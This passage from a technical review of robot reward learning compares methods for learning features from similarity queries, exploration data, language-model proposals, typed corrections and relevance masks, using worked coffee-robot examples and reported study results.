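The random encoder often did better than encoders pretrained on comparisons. The researchers used each method in its best configuration, which meant freezing the encoder for SIRL and letting training on the new person's comparisons change it for all the others. The random encoder therefore learned features and reward together from scratch. The encoders pretrained on comparisons could also change, but they started from features that merely correlated with the reward in the earlier data. Bobu, Liu and colleagues conclude that starting from the wrong features can be worse than not pretraining at all.

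Pretraining on one person's comparisons can miss a distinction that someone else needs. If she gives d and t equal weight, a trip that clears the laptop with a tipped mug (1, 0) has the same reward as one that carries an upright mug over the laptop (0, 1). Her comparisons therefore don't train the encoder to tell the two trips apart, but a housemate who cares only about the mug needs it to. In a similarity query, the two trips would count as very different.

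Pretraining on more people adds such distinctions, but for a fixed total number of questions, each person answers fewer. With 1,000 comparisons, 10 people answer 100 each, while 50 people answer only 20 each. In the grid, the encoder trained on 10 people predicted the true features better than those trained on one person or on 50, and the one trained on 50 did worse than random. On the arm, no number of people was clearly best. SIRL avoids this choice because it uses one set of answers for all later rewards.

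On the arm, SIRL's learned rewards were no better than random after 100 similarity queries, and its encoder could not improve in the fourth step because it was frozen. Each answer picks one of three pairs, so it provides at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits, and 100 answers provide at most 158 bits about how to reduce 2,037 inputs to a few features. SIRL overtook the other methods at 500 queries. In the grid, 100 queries gave about the same accuracy as 1,000.

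The evaluation favours SIRL somewhat. All methods that used human answers got the same number of questions, but a pairwise comparison provides at most one bit and requires watching two trajectories, instead of the three in a similarity question. The simulated person also based every similarity answer on exactly the four features that the later rewards used.

### Ten people, one representation

The researchers recruited ten people aged 20 to 28, most with a technical background. They simplified the arm scene to two features, height above the table and distance from the laptop, and explained both to the participants. Each person answered 100 similarity queries, and the researchers trained one encoder on all 1,000 answers. Each person then received a scenario with a preference, such as keeping the arm high above the table to avoid smoke in the kitchen, and made 100 comparisons based on that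 preference. The researchers fitted the reward on 70 of these and tested it on the other 30.

SIRL's feature prediction error was about half that of the random encoder. Its rewards were also more accurate on average (p = 0.025), but the gain was much smaller than in simulation. The researchers attribute the smaller gain partly to the interface, which showed three-dimensional motion on a flat screen. Some people found that their judgement changed with the viewing angle. People's comparisons also contained errors, since both methods became slightly more accurate when simulated people made the comparisons instead.

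To test whether a newcomer could use other people's features, the researchers trained the encoder on nine participants' similarity answers and fitted the reward for the tenth, repeating this for each participant. Accuracy was almost the same as with everyone's answers, and again higher than with the random encoder (p = 0.043). A newcomer could therefore get a personal reward without answering any similarity queries. But all ten participants had heard about the same two features, so it is not surprising that their answers transferred. Answers may transfer less well between people at home, where one person may care about noise and another about speed.

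SIRL is meant for people who cannot name their features, but the study did not test this case either, because the researchers named the features for the participants. Bobu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they almost "engineered" the participants' representation, and suggest a study with people who already live with a robot.

### Is similarity free of preference?

SIRL can reuse its encoder for different people only if their similarity answers do not depend on what they want. This is doubtful when several features change at once. Suppose both features run from 0 to 1, and the robot shows these three trips:

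| Trip | Distance from laptop | Mug upright |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

A differs from B only in tilt and from C only in distance from the laptop. If both features count equally, A is as similar to B as it is to C. An owner who worries mainly about the laptop will pick A and B as the closest pair, while a housemate who worries about spills will pick A and C. Each answer partly reflects the person's weights, so pooling the answers gives the encoder conflicting training signals.

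The harm depends on how strong the preference is. If the laptop counts twice as much for the owner, her answers stretch the embedding along that feature, and the robot can correct for this when it fits a reward. If she ignores tilt completely, the encoder may lose it, and the housemate cannot recover it if the encoder is frozen. The simulations could not reveal this problem because the simulated person measured similarity the same way whatever the later reward. In the user study, however, some participants reported struggling to trade off the two features.

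If all three trips in a query keep the mug upright and differ only in distance from the laptop, the owner doesn't have to weigh distance against tilt. Bobu, Liu and colleagues argue that similarity queries still have an advantage over comparisons, because a person judging similarity can consider all the tasks they have in mind, including those in which tilt matters. They also suggest using the features learned so far to choose later queries.

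Similarity judgements can also be tied to a specific purpose. Jeong, Chen and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives*, study a robot that offers a substitute when it cannot safely pick up the requested object. A red bowl may be a good substitute for a red mug when someone is sorting the kitchen by colour, but not when she wants a drink. They therefore trained a SIRL encoder for each purpose, using a simulated person and hand-written descriptions of ten kitchen objects. The encoders picked the most similar object in 12 of 15 combinations of object and purpose. A text-embedding model and the language model GPT-4o each got 9 right, although both received a description of the purpose. When colour mattered, both matched the red mug with a white one.

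In another test, the researchers compared the robot's suggestions with substitutes that 20 people had called acceptable. SIRL and GPT-4o both did well, so the extra training had no clear benefit there. But the first result suggests that "Which two are most alike?" has no single answer unless people know what the objects are for.

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) learns similarity and preference together. It trains an encoder on a set of trajectories that a person likes and a set that she doesn't, and uses similarity to the liked set as the reward. In a small test, a simulated two-jointed arm learned to reach its target counterclockwise, as the labeller preferred, even where this lowered its task reward. This approach suits a single preference, but the training does not specifically encourage the encoder to keep features that matter only to someone else.

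### Features from what people try out

Answering hundreds of similarity queries is tedious and does not bring the user any closer to a robot she likes. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) present CLEA, a method that learns features from choices people already make when they set up a new robot. Users browse through possible behaviours, try the ones that look interesting and skip the rest.

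Twenty-five people designed signals for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that finds objects in a room. The signals had to show when the robot was idle, was searching, had the object, or had found the object but needed help. Each signal combined a video on the robot's screen, a sound and a head movement, from a library of 5,192 videos, 867 sounds and 2,125 head movements. People could search and scroll through up to 100 options at a time and play any of them on the robot. On average, each person tried about 73 behaviours, at 9 seconds each. They could also choose the best of three suggested behaviours, but each choice took 27 seconds.

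CLEA divides the options on each screen into those the person tried and those she ignored. It then forms triplets from two options in one group and one in the other, and trains an encoder with the same two-sided loss as SIRL. If someone tries 4 of 100 sounds, there are 576 triplets with two tried sounds and 18,240 with two ignored ones. As with the pairs from a feature trace, the triplets contain much less information than their number suggests, since they all come from four choices.

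The labels are also cruder than answers to similarity queries. A dog's bark and a siren may have nothing in common except that a user skipped both, and she may have tried two other sounds for different reasons. Her choices also depend on what she wants. CLEA relies on averaging over many people, which places behaviours close together when people tend to try or ignore them together. Many of the behaviours people tried seemed unrelated to their own final designs, but Dennler and colleagues think these choices helped predict what others liked.

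To test the features, 42 new people each ranked ten sets of five behaviours. The researchers trained a reward network for each person on 70% of the data and tested it on the rest. They compared a version of CLEA that also trained its encoder as an autoencoder with a network that learned features and reward together from one person's rankings:

| Behaviour | CLEA with autoencoder | Features and reward together |
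|---|---|---|
| Videos | 0.973 | 0.938 |
| Sounds | 0.940 | 0.902 |
| Head movements | 0.971 | 0.569 |

These accuracies may be slightly too high. The fifth and tenth sets consisted of winners from earlier sets, so the test data may have included behaviours used in training. CLEA without the autoencoder reached 0.955 for videos and 0.976 for head movements, but 0.887 for sounds, where joint learning did slightly better.

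For head movements, a random encoder did about as well as CLEA. In this study the random encoder stayed frozen, whereas joint learning also started with random values but then trained the encoder on one person's few rankings. Most of the gap between 0.971 and 0.569 therefore seems to come from freezing the encoder, not from the exploration data. For videos and sounds, CLEA with the autoencoder beat the random encoder, so the exploration data probably helped there.

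Dennler and colleagues also tried a weighted sum in place of the reward network. They measured how closely the direction of the estimated weights matched that of the true weights, averaged over 100 comparisons, with 1 for a perfect match. They used the embedding of each person's favourite behaviour as the true weights. A version of CLEA scored highest in 13 of 15 tests with different kinds of behaviour and embedding sizes, but even the best scores were only 0.18 to 0.44. CLEA on its own won just one test, and the best version varied with the kind of behaviour. For example, training as an autoencoder could worsen results for head movements because frightened and excited gestures use similar joint positions but mean very different things to people. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) also fits a weighted sum to people's rankings, and lists contrastive learning among the ways to obtain the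 features.

CLEA would be harder to use for the coffee robot. People could judge a video from a single frame, or a head movement from a graph of joint angles, and decide in seconds whether to try it. It is less clear what summary would show an owner that a trip passes too close to her laptop. Dennler and colleagues expect such summaries to matter more as behaviours get more complex. They also warn that people who already know their robot may have little reason to explore, in which case the data would stop coming in after the first few days.

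## Having a language model write the features

FERL, SIRL and CLEA all start with a robot that has no information about what people tend to care about. It has to learn from its owner that a mug above a laptop is worse than a mug above a bare table, which almost anyone already knows. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which contains many such judgements. *LaMPP* (2023) proposed using language models as a general source of priors, which are estimates of what is likely before seeing any data about the task. It tested this on labelling images, robot navigation and recognising actions in videos.

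In reward learning, a prior can favour some features over others. When the owner's demonstration curves around the laptop, it differs from a straight path in many ways, including the height of the arm's third joint. Distance from the laptop is a far more plausible reason for the curve than the joint's height.

Common sense is not enough to determine whether she cares about laptop distance or tilt if the two always change together in her feedback, since both are plausible reasons. It also doesn't determine how long a detour she would accept. Most of the methods below therefore have the language model write the features and then fit the weights to her feedback, whereas Sapora and colleagues have it write the whole reward.

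In an experiment in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a language model wrote a complete reward for a simulated walking task, without any rounds of revision. It picked the right three quantities (forward speed, upright posture and torso height) but weighted them badly. Its formula penalized walking faster than 1 metre per second and standing taller than 1.2 metres, neither of which is a mistake in this task, and it rewarded the robot for not moving forward.

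### Finding a feature from two trajectories

Peng and colleagues call their method ALGAE. It needs a few demonstrations, a short description of the task and scene, and a starting set of features, and then repeats six steps:

1. The robot fits weights over its current features so that they explain the demonstrations as well as possible.
2. It plans the best trajectory under the resulting reward.
3. If this trajectory is close enough to the demonstrated one, the robot stops.
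4. Otherwise, it sends both trajectories to a language model, along with the descriptions and a list of its current features. It asks for the one missing feature that best explains the difference.
5. The language model writes code that computes this feature from the state.
6. The robot adds the feature to its set and returns to the first step.

Suppose the coffee robot has only one feature, the distance to its goal. It plans a straight path over the laptop, while the owner's demonstration goes around the laptop. The language model proposes horizontal distance to the laptop as a new feature. With this feature and a newly fitted weight, the robot also goes around the laptop, but it tips the mug. Its trajectory now differs from the demonstration mainly in tilt, so the language model can propose tilt in the next round.

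Ratliff and colleagues' 2007 method used much the same loop. Their classifier accepted any difference between the planned and demonstrated paths as a new feature, while ALGAE looks for a difference that would make sense to a person. ALGAE gives the language model the planned trajectory instead of the weights because Peng and colleagues expect behaviour to be easier for it to interpret.

The language model had some help in the coffee scene. It received all 21 × 97 numbers of each trajectory and the code that produced them. The scene description listed only a person, a laptop and a tabletop, so there were few wrong objects to choose from. The prompt also included a warning that the cup might slip and a suggestion to think about the robot's position and orientation.

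### Tests with new goals and moved objects

Peng and colleagues tested the learned rewards in scenes where either the goal or the relevant object had moved since the demonstrations. The table gives the results for the coffee scene. Each column is a separate test with one missing feature. A score of 1 means the best possible trajectory and 0 the worst. In each cell, the first number is for new goals and the second is for moved objects.

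| Method | Laptop | Table height | Tilt | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALGAE | 0.90 / 0.93 | 0.68 / 0.65 | 0.73 / 0.67 | 0.66 / 0.53 |
| Language model proposes all features at once | 0.53 / 0.54 | 0.51 / 0.45 | 0.58 / 0.59 | 0.54 / 0.50 |
| Language model proposes all features and weights | 0.63 / 0.61 | 0.48 / 0.56 | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.67 / 0.53 |
| Reward learned from the full state | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.37 / 0.31 | 0.35 / 0.31 | 0.39 / 0.44 |
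| Random trajectory | 0.37 / 0.38 | 0.39 / 0.34 | 0.36 / 0.36 | 0.38 / 0.38 |

Learning from the full state did about as well as picking a trajectory at random, as one would expect of a reward that fits the demonstrations through coincidences. ALGAE's advantage was largest for the laptop, but for the person it did no better than a language model that proposed features and weights without seeing any demonstration. The averages come from only three runs with five test scenes each, so some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

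In three small grid worlds, where a robot had to avoid a stove, avoid lava or reach water, ALGAE scored at least 0.99. The two methods that proposed everything at once scored between 0.72 and 0.90, and Peng and colleagues found that they produced many irrelevant features. On the arm, fitting the weights to demonstrations gave no clear improvement over letting the language model choose them. A few demonstrations probably can't determine the weights of a long list of features, so fitting is useful only once the list is short.

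ALGAE also worked on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. In one task, Spot had to carry a wet rag to the bin without dripping on a textbook. A person gave three demonstrations per task by remote control. ALGAE beat the language model's complete rewards by more than it had in simulation because the room contained more irrelevant objects, and the complete rewards included the robot's position relative to all of them. The researchers restricted the robot to poses they knew to be safe, which also limited how badly any method could fail.

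The evidence is weakest at the third step of the loop, where the robot decides whether the planned and demonstrated trajectories are close enough. The simulated robot compared them on the true features, which it was supposed to discover and which a deployed robot does not have. A deployed robot could compare the trajectories on its own features, but without a laptop feature, a path over the laptop may look as good as a path around it. If it compared all 97 numbers instead, it would keep finding differences that don't matter and might keep adding features to explain them. ALGAE's main advantage over the other language-model methods was its short list of features, and the test on true features helped keep that list short. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and consider a person's judgement the ideal test.

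### Editing features with typed corrections

ALGAE can only add features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, the paper that distinguishes incomplete, oversized and badly scoped feature sets, presents a method called FLEX that can edit all three. The owner watches the robot and types a correction. FLEX adds a missing feature, generalizes features that are too narrow and masks those that don't matter. The robot then fits the weights to demonstrations. The idea is to learn which features matter from language and how much they matter from demonstrations, because each is good evidence for its part.

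Suppose the coffee robot's features are the distance to the goal and the distance to a wooden bowl, and the owner types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!"

Before adding a feature, FLEX prompts a language model to check whether the existing features explain the correction. They don't, so the model proposes the distance to the laptop as a new feature and writes a function that computes it. The prompt also includes an instruction not to propose a feature just because an object is in the scene.

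To generalize, FLEX starts from a statement of the correction's purpose in at most two sentences, such as "coffee can damage electronic devices." The language model then checks each feature against this purpose and may replace the object in the feature with a property. The researchers gave every object a list of properties. The laptop is rectangular, metal and electronic, and a phone elsewhere in the house is lightweight, metal and electronic. Both devices are metal and electronic, but only "electronic" fits the purpose, so the new feature measures the distance to anything labeled electronic.

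To mask features, FLEX asks whether the reward needs each one. The distance to the bowl gets a 0, so FLEX removes it. Asking about each feature separately gave more consistent answers than asking about the whole list at once.

The order matters because a new feature may need generalizing, and whether a feature is relevant can depend on its final form. In a different order, FLEX would have to go through the edits more than once.

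The prompt for the arm shows the language model how to define nearness, using a finished example function for the distance to a book. The function is zero when the hand is more than 0.4 metres away and rises steadily as the hand gets closer, so the language model mainly has to replace the book with a laptop. The example also averages over all matching objects, which can cause trouble when the feature is generalized beyond laptops. With only a laptop on the table, a mug directly above it gets the value 0.4. Adding a phone that is out of range lowers the average to 0.2, which, with the same weight, halves the penalty for passing over the laptop.

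### Seven combinations of faults

The researchers tested FLEX on a nine-by-nine grid in which a robot must avoid a hot stove and kettle but can ignore a fridge, and on a similar grid with lava, a swamp and a meadow. They built seven cases that require different combinations of edits. In the kitchen, the correction was always "Don't burn yourself on the stove." They compared FLEX with a version of ALGAE that also reads the correction, with a method that starts from an exhaustive list of features and masks the irrelevant ones, and with a single request for a complete new feature set.

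| Edits needed | FLEX | ALGAE | Exhaustive list, then mask | Single request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalize | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add, generalize | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add, mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Mask, generalize | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

The single request also used GPT-4o, but its results varied widely. It nearly matched FLEX when the robot had to add and mask features, but got only 0.64 when the robot had to add a single feature. Breaking the edit into small questions therefore made the language model more reliable.

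The researchers built these cases around FLEX's three edits, so a method without one of them predictably fails where that edit is needed. The cases also show that a correction alone does not determine the right edit. In three of the kitchen cases, the robot starts with the same two features, the distances to the goal and the fridge, and receives the same sentence. In one it should add the stove and generalize it to heat sources, in another it should add the stove and mask the fridge, and in the third it should do all three. The right edits must therefore also depend on something else, such as which objects are present.

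The researchers tested each edit separately 105 times. Adding gave the wrong result in 8.6% of trials, generalizing in 5.7% and masking in 3.8%. If these errors were independent, all three edits would be right for about 83% of corrections, and a run of five corrections would be free of errors only about 39% of the time. The scores in the table are still high, which suggests that many wrong edits do little harm, perhaps because learning from the demonstrations gives an unnecessary feature a small weight.

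### Five corrections in a row

A robot at home would receive corrections over weeks while objects come and go. The researchers simulated this with an arm carrying coffee, using five scenes:

1. Only a bowl is on the table. The owner mistakenly thinks it matters and types "Go near the bowl." The robot adds a feature for it.
2. A laptop appears next to the bowl, and she asks the robot not to spill on it.
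3. The bowl now overlaps the laptop, so one feature pulls the robot towards the bowl while the other pushes it away from the laptop. She tells it to ignore the bowl.
4. A phone overlaps the laptop. The robot avoids both, although it may have a feature only for the laptop, and she is satisfied.
5. The laptop is gone. A robot that tracks only laptops now carries coffee over the phone.

In the fourth scene, the owner can't tell from the robot's behaviour that its feature is too narrow, so good behaviour in today's kitchen is weak evidence that the robot has the right features.

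The researchers also built sequences in which the arm carries a lit candle past flammable objects or a bowling ball past fragile ones. After every correction, they tested the robot on all five scenes to see whether it had forgotten earlier lessons and how well it was prepared for later ones. FLEX learned the true reward after one or two corrections and kept performing well, which suggests it often generalized from the laptop to all electronics before the phone appeared. The other methods needed more corrections and got worse as corrections accumulated, because they collected spurious features and could not broaden old ones.

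Twelve people, five of them with little or no experience of robots, then typed their own corrections in these scenes. Each person gave five corrections with each of FLEX, ALGAE and the masking method. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for performing the task, understanding what they meant and leaving other behaviour unchanged. They rated it significantly higher than the masking method only for understanding. FLEX also had the highest average ratings for ease of use and collaboration, but those differences could be due to chance.

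The study shows that FLEX can handle ordinary people's wording, but it doesn't test whether the method can learn what they want, because the researchers chose the preference for each task and showed participants a goal trajectory. The study ran in simulation because some of the competing methods made the arm move erratically. The researchers later combined the typed corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm. FLEX again learned the intended reward by the end of each sequence, but no participant corrected a physical robot while it was learning.

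In Shankar, Ding and Gao's *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), ten adults with paralysis described in their own words how they felt about a robot's behaviour in simulated meal preparation. Language models turned these descriptions into decision trees that control the robot. This took participants significantly less effort than traditional methods, and occupational therapists judged that the results reflected the participants' preferences. The study supports using people's own words to personalize robots, but it isn't evidence for FLEX's way of combining features with fitted weights, because the decision trees are fixed rules rather than a reward.

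### Using an old reward with new objects

FLEX rewrites a feature to cover new objects. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) leaves the features and weights as they are and has a language model translate the new scene into the old one. The language model infers the owner's purpose from demonstrations, so she doesn't have to type anything.

The language model receives the person's demonstrations along with trajectories from a simple controller, such as one that always takes the shortest path. Both are given as named feature values with explanations rather than as raw coordinates. The model suggests three possible purposes, ranked by likelihood, and has to describe categories instead of individual objects. From "the coffee stays away from the laptop" it might infer that liquids should stay away from electronics. It then looks for a question that captures what the relevant objects have in common.

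When the robot meets a new scene, the language model matches each unfamiliar object to one from training or marks it as irrelevant. A phone might become a laptop for the purposes of the reward, while its position stays the same:

reward of new trajectory τ′ = R(f(τ′))

Here f replaces the new objects with their matches, and R is the old reward. The researchers repeat the matching ten times and take the most common result to reduce random variation.

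The right match depends on the purpose. Modelling clay belongs with a paintbrush if the owner is packing art supplies, but not if she is setting aside painting supplies. Jeong and colleagues found the same with their red mug, but needed similarity answers for each purpose. GIFT is meant to infer the purpose from the demonstrations.

Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects: carrying a mug, sweeping items away from a spill, packing a backpack and storing things in a drawer. They compared it with matching by appearance, matching by the similarity of object descriptions, and a language model that wasn't given the purpose. For pairs of new trajectories, they measured how often the translated reward was higher for the one the simulated person preferred. GIFT did about 20% better than the next best method on the backpack and drawer tasks, and 7% better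 on the other two.

The other methods made understandable mistakes. Toothbrushes and broomsticks were closer to a paintbrush than modelling clay was, in both appearance and description. In the task of storing valuables, a paper ring resembled a diamond ring more than a laptop did. The language model that was not given a purpose often labelled relevant objects irrelevant because it lacked the information that made them relevant. On a real arm, GIFT favoured packing the clay and storing a phone, but it only scored small sets of prepared trajectories.

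They also prove a limit on how much the translation can change the reward. If the language model rates the similarity of each new state to its match as K, from 0 to 1, and the learned reward changes by at most L times any dissimilarity, then

|R(f(τ′)) − R(τ′)| ≤ L Σ (1 − K), summed over all states in τ′

With L = 2 and a similarity of 0.9 in each of five states, the change is at most 2 × 5 × 0.1 = 1. However, the bound compares the translated reward with the old reward's score for the new scene. A reward learned without any phones may give a scene with a phone an arbitrary score, so the translated reward can be close to that score and still far from what the owner wants. The method also uses only similarities of 0 and 1, so a wrong match that the language model accepts counts as perfect.

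The language model may also describe the purpose too broadly or too narrowly, which changes the matches. GIFT does not yet measure its confidence in the purpose or query the owner when that confidence is low.

### Preferences that go against common sense

ALGAE, FLEX and GIFT were tested on preferences that most people would share, such as keeping coffee off electronics and flames away from paper. Peng and colleagues note that ALGAE works only if the language model's priors match what the person wants, and FLEX, according to its paper, breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences.

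Suppose the owner doesn't worry about her old laptop but wants to protect the wooden bowl beside it, which belonged to her grandmother. Her demonstration goes around both. The language model will probably propose distance to the laptop as a feature, and a weight on that feature explains the demonstration well, so ALGAE stops. The robot has replaced her unusual preference with a common one, and neither the demonstration nor the planned path reveals the mistake. If the bowl had stood alone, the laptop feature would not have explained her detour, and the language model would have had to propose another feature. A strong prior does the most harm when demonstrations are ambiguous, which is also when the robot relies on the prior most.

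With FLEX, she could type that the robot should stay away from the bowl. But the bowl's listed properties are wooden, lightweight, round and dishware. None of these has to do with inheritance, so if FLEX generalizes at all, the robot may avoid every plate in the kitchen. Some preferences are also hard to put into words. According to the paper, people may struggle to describe the relevant features of fast movements or soft objects.

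The common-sense knowledge in a language model may itself be wrong. *When to Personalize Household Object Search* (2026) warns that text generated by a language model may reflect the model's assumptions instead of how households live. The paper therefore combines personalized guesses with general statistics on where people keep things.

Another remedy is to let the robot ask the person. In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) tried this with robots that copy demonstrations without learning a reward. If a person behaves differently in two scenes and the instruction doesn't explain why, a language model lists possible hidden preferences and gives each a probability. The robot then computes the entropy of these probabilities, which is higher when they are more even. For probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.57 bits, and the robot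 could go ahead with the likeliest preference. For three equal probabilities, it is 1.58 bits, and the robot should ask. This suits a request such as "pick up my favorite object", where the language model has no basis for a guess. It helps less with the grandmother's bowl, because the probabilities come from the same language model, which may give a high probability to the laptop being the reason.

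### Corrections about how much a feature matters

FLEX treats a correction as evidence only about which features matter. If the owner types "Stay even further away from the laptop", the robot already has the right feature but needs to give it a larger weight. FLEX doesn't use the message to adjust the weight, so she has to give another demonstration to convey that.

Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, use both parts. Their robot has a fixed list of features, and the person pushes it and speaks at the same time. A language model picks out the features that her words concern, suggests a change μ in the weight of each, and states how confident it is. The robot then updates each weight θ:

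new θ = θ + (σ² ΔΦ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1)

ΔΦ is the change her push caused in the feature's total, and σ² is large when the language model's uncertainty is high. A higher Λ keeps the weight closer to its old value. Λ is low for features her words are about and high for all others.

In an invented example, the owner pushes the robot's arm away from the laptop, which raises the laptop-distance and tilt features by 0.5 each. If the robot learned from the push alone, it would raise both weights equally. But the owner also says "even further from the laptop", and the language model's suggested increase for the laptop-distance weight is μ = 2. With Λ = 1 and low uncertainty in that suggestion (σ² = 0.1), the weight rises by (0.05 + 2) / 1.1, or about 1.86. With high uncertainty (σ² = 10), it rises by only (5 + 2) / 11, or about 0.64, and most of that comes from the push. For tilt, with Λ = 100, μ =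 0 and σ² = 10, the weight rises by only 0.005.

In simulation, the researchers separated the effects of the two uses of language by measuring the squared error of the learned weights after scaling. In a driving scene with a traffic cone and a puddle, the error was 0.59 with physical corrections alone, 0.30 when language only selected the relevant features, and 0.08 when it also suggested changes to the weights. In an arm task, the three errors were 0.102, 0.100 and 0.044, so selecting features hardly helped. The suggested weight changes, which FLEX leaves out, can therefore be very informative, at least when physical corrections are the only other feedback. FLEX has full demonstrations, which give more information about the weights than physical corrections do.

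Abi Nader and colleagues had 15 people teach a simulated car with a steering wheel and their voice. Errors were significantly lower with both kinds of feedback together than with steering or language alone. As in the FLEX study, participants had first seen the behaviour they were to teach. QuickLAP also cannot add a feature, so if the laptop is missing from its list, no correction will make the robot avoid it. The FLEX paper suggests learning from both parts of a correction as future work.

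## Telling the learner which inputs to ignore

ALGAE, FLEX and QuickLAP all need a formula for every feature. A less demanding approach keeps the reward as a neural network over the raw inputs, as in deep IRL, and adds only a relevance mask, which has a 1 for each input that may affect the reward and a 0 for every other input. If the owner cares only about her laptop, the mask has a 1 for the positions of the robot's hand and the laptop and a 0 for everything else. The network still has to learn from her demonstrations how the reward depends on those positions.

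A mask can't correct a network that misreads a relevant input, as in Tien and colleagues' feeding task.

### Asking which feature decided a choice

When people learn a task themselves, they ask what matters. Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, showed 12 people two videos of each of four simple tasks and let them ask questions before trying the tasks. They asked about 40 questions each on average, and 82% of the questions were feature queries, which concern some aspect of the task in general, such as whether it matters how one grasps a block. Only 4% were requests for another demonstration or a suggested action.

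In a second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot three kitchen skills and answered its questions. Thirteen of them considered feature queries the smartest kind of question. An answer took 7 seconds on average, compared with 24 seconds for a new demonstration. But some people did not understand the question at first, and one could not answer yes or no about pouring from different heights because "it depended". The researchers scripted the questions and used a different skill for each kind of question, so the ratings may partly reflect the skills.

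Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, use such answers to learn a reward. After each comparison, their robot asks which feature was most responsible for the person's preference. They assume that people usually name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward. In the form they use to fit the model to real users, the probability of naming feature f is

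P(f | θ) = exp(β |θ_f ΔΦ_f|) / Σ exp(β |θ_i ΔΦ_i|), summed over all features i

where ΔΦ_f is the difference between the two trajectories in the total of feature f.

Suppose the coffee robot shows its owner two trips that differ by 0.6 in both laptop distance and uprightness. As in the earlier example, her choice can't distinguish the weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). If she also says she chose based on laptop distance, the probability of that answer under the three sets of weights is 0.77, 0.50 and 0.23, with β = 1. A robot that considered the three equally likely should now assign (2, 0) a probability of about 51%, and five such answers would raise this to 89%.

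The answer does not show that tilt is irrelevant, though. The weights (10, −8), which describe an owner who likes her cup on its side, also give that answer a probability of 0.77, because the laptop still contributes 1.2 more than the tilt. A mask with a 0 for tilt would rule out those weights.

Basu and colleagues had ten students train a simulated car in two ways, once with 20 plain comparisons and once with 20 comparisons that included a feature question. In new scenes, the students preferred the car trained with feature questions 74% of the time. In a pilot study, people also compared trajectories more reliably when they had to name a feature. This may be because the algorithm chose pairs that differed in only a few features when it asked feature questions, and such pairs are easier to judge. The method requires features that the person can understand. The two kinds of question also took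 different amounts of effort to answer, which the study did not equalize.

### Learning from what people leave out

An owner might say she chose a trip because it stayed away from the laptop, without mentioning tilt. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, treat this omission as evidence that tilt did not matter to her. They create new comparisons by swapping the values of the unmentioned features, and assume that her choice would stay the same.

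Suppose trip A has a laptop distance of 0.9 and an uprightness of 0.8, while trip B has 0.5 and 0.4. The owner picks A and mentions only the laptop. The robot then adds a comparison with the uprightness values swapped, so that A has (0.9, 0.4) and B has (0.5, 0.8), and again counts A as her choice. A is more upright in the real comparison and less upright in the invented one, so for any given weight on laptop distance, the two choices together are most probable if the weight on uprightness is 0.

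If she leaves five features unmentioned, one answer yields up to 2⁵ − 1 = 31 new comparisons. All 31 depend on the unmentioned features not mattering to her, so if one does matter, they are all unreliable.

Peng and colleagues assume that tilt is irrelevant only for the values in this pair, and swap only those. The robot could instead treat tilt as irrelevant in general and try any value, including an upside-down mug. The narrower assumption is more cautious, which is sensible because the owner may have ignored tilt only because neither trip would have spilled anything.

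They tested the method on choices between mushrooms with six features, using a weighted sum of the features as the reward. It learned more accurate rewards from fewer examples than a method that used plain comparisons, especially when few features mattered. It also did better on a flight-booking task, where GPT-4 turned real people's descriptions into lists of relevant features.

In a study with 36 people, 12 for each kind of question, stating a preference about every feature took significantly longer than plain comparisons, but describing only the important features did not. The groups were too small to rule out that describing those features takes modestly more effort. Because participants answered according to a reward function the researchers gave them, the study does not show how often people leave out something they care about.

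### From an instruction to a mask

The coffee robot could also get its mask from an instruction in ordinary language. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) does this for a robot arm that carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person.

Each state consists of 19 numbers: three for the position of the arm's hand, nine for its rotation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table. GPT-4o receives the instruction and a description of these inputs, and has to explain whether the robot needs each one. For "Stay away from the laptop", a correct mask keeps the six numbers for the hand and laptop positions and marks the other 13 as irrelevant. The language model does not receive the demonstration at this stage.

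The reward network receives the full state and the instruction, so one network can serve many preferences. An encoder turns the instruction into a scale and a shift for each of the 19 inputs, and further layers compute the reward from the scaled and shifted inputs. The network could learn to ignore an input by setting its scale to zero, but training on a few demonstrations may not lead it to do so.

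The mask provides that reason through an additional loss. During training, the method takes a state s, adds a random number between 0 and 1 to a single irrelevant input j, and measures how much the reward changes:

L_mask = Σ (1 − m_j) |r(s with input j changed) − r(s)|, summed over all states s and inputs j, then averaged over the demonstrations

Here m_j is the mask's entry for input j, so changes in relevant inputs add nothing to L_mask. The total loss is L_IRL + λ L_mask, where L_IRL measures how badly the reward explains the demonstrations under the noisily rational model. The researchers set λ to 10 in simulation and 1 on the real robot.

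Suppose the inputs were laptop distance and uprightness, and the reward a weighted sum of the two. The random number averages 0.5, so a weight w on an irrelevant input adds an average penalty of 0.5|w| per state. If the mask marks uprightness as irrelevant, the penalty is 0 for the weights (2, 0), 0.5 for (1, 1) and 1 for (0, 2). It favours (2, 0) because it applies only to the weight on uprightness, whereas an ordinary penalty on absolute weights applies to both.

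### Penalizing inputs or deleting them

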